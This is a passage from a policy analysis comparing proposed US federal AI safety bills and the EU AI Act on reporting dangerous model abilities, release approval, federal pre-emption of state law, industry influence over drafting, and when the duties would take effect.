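| EU AI Act | Reassess and reduce the risk | No new duty unless the Commission asks | Model may be on sale, but the Commission can restrict it |
| Amodei's outline | Keep the model out of work on its successors | Still waiting | On sale only if it passed the tests and its safeguards were adequate |
| FRONTIER Act | Follow the company's own framework | No report due yet | Model may be on sale, and the government has at least one verifier's report |
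| MONITOR Act | No approval needed for internal use | Prepare evidence for approval | On sale only if the government approved it |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside the company can alert the government | Internal use continues only if the model meets federal standards | On sale only if it meets the standards and nobody has blocked it |

On day 1, the government would probably hear about the ability only under the SAFE AI Act. Its evaluators might have found the problem a week earlier, when they tested the model for internal use. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline applies to incidents, and a dangerous ability is not an incident until something goes wrong. The company would have to mention the ability in its next quarterly summary, which could arrive just before the release. An attentive verifier could warn officials sooner, but the bill requires a report only every six months.

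The decision on day 90 also differs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could publish its test results and release the model. The commerce secretary could intervene only if the danger was "present or impending", and the company would argue that its filters had prevented such a danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the July bill lets developers decide whether to release seriously threatening models. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to convince the government before releasing the model.

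But a company that never released the model would not need government approval under the MONITOR Act. It could keep using the model internally, perhaps to build a more dangerous successor. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay that use by two or three months. Any of these proposals would be better if it required companies to report a newly discovered dangerous ability within 72 hours, whether or not the model had done anything harmful.

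### Should federal law override the states?

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. This would have affected much more than laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal safety plan so far but judged it harmful overall because of its effect on state law.

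The July bill was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, while generally leaving them free to regulate how people use AI, according to Policy Gradients. But the ban would have taken effect immediately, with no end date, and the federal verification system might have taken years to build. ARI feared that states would lose their powers before anything replaced them. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

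Companies reasonably object to 50 sets of rules. A developer might have to give several states similar information in different formats, and two states could demand audits that tested different things. But the developer could meet most conflicting deadlines by following the shortest one, and Congress could standardise the forms without lowering the requirements.

A floor therefore seems better while nobody knows which rules work. It would also preserve a check on a federal agency that became too close to the industry. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. That gives AI companies a stronger reason to seek a federal ceiling soon and Congress a reason to ask for much more in return.

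### Companies writing their own rules

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, since officials currently have broad, if doubtful, powers. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call that act the least prescriptive of the three bills.

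These facts don't make the companies' ideas bad. Amodei's waiting period would put some burden on Anthropic, and his outline would let states go further and keep companies liable even when they complied with federal law. Developers also know which tests are practical, and lawmakers can use that knowledge without letting a company decide when the government may intervene. In September a coalition asked the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. That division of work is sensible, provided the government hires people who can write the standards.

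Anthropic's October draft also shows why public drafting matters. In its June framework, the company opposed overriding state law unless the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The October draft would have overridden some state laws while setting a high bar for blocking a model. Outsiders could compare the two only because someone leaked the draft.

### Protection for large companies and power for officials

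The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned in a September paper that AI rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect established companies. The money thresholds spare most start-ups, but a growing company could face a sudden jump in costs when it crossed one. The FRONTIER Act's three groups soften the jump, while Jayapal's charters would make it worse, because a new competitor worth $1 billion would need a favourable vote in Congress, where larger companies already have lobbyists.

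Requiring Congress to approve each company would also invite political favours. The SAFE AI Act raises a related concern because it would let one cabinet member block a release. This power would suit the same limits as an emergency stop, including orders that lapse unless a judge extends them. Rejecting all these bills would not remove the danger, since officials suspended Anthropic's models in June without any of them.

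### When the duties would begin

Parts of the FRONTIER Act could start even later than the SAFE AI Act, whose most obvious defect is its 18-month delay. The July text gives officials 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. If they issued the first licence three months after that, the largest companies would then have a year to hire a verifier, whose first report could take another six months. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, the government might not receive a verifier's report until October 2029, 27 months later.

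An agency needs time to hire staff and write workable rules, as the EU's postponed duties show. But companies could start reporting break-ins, preserving logs and protecting whistleblowers within weeks, because these duties don't depend on new standards. The SAFE AI Act already takes this approach to emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could issue almost immediately. Congress could do the same for testing by letting CAISI examine the most capable models under interim rules while it writes the permanent ones.
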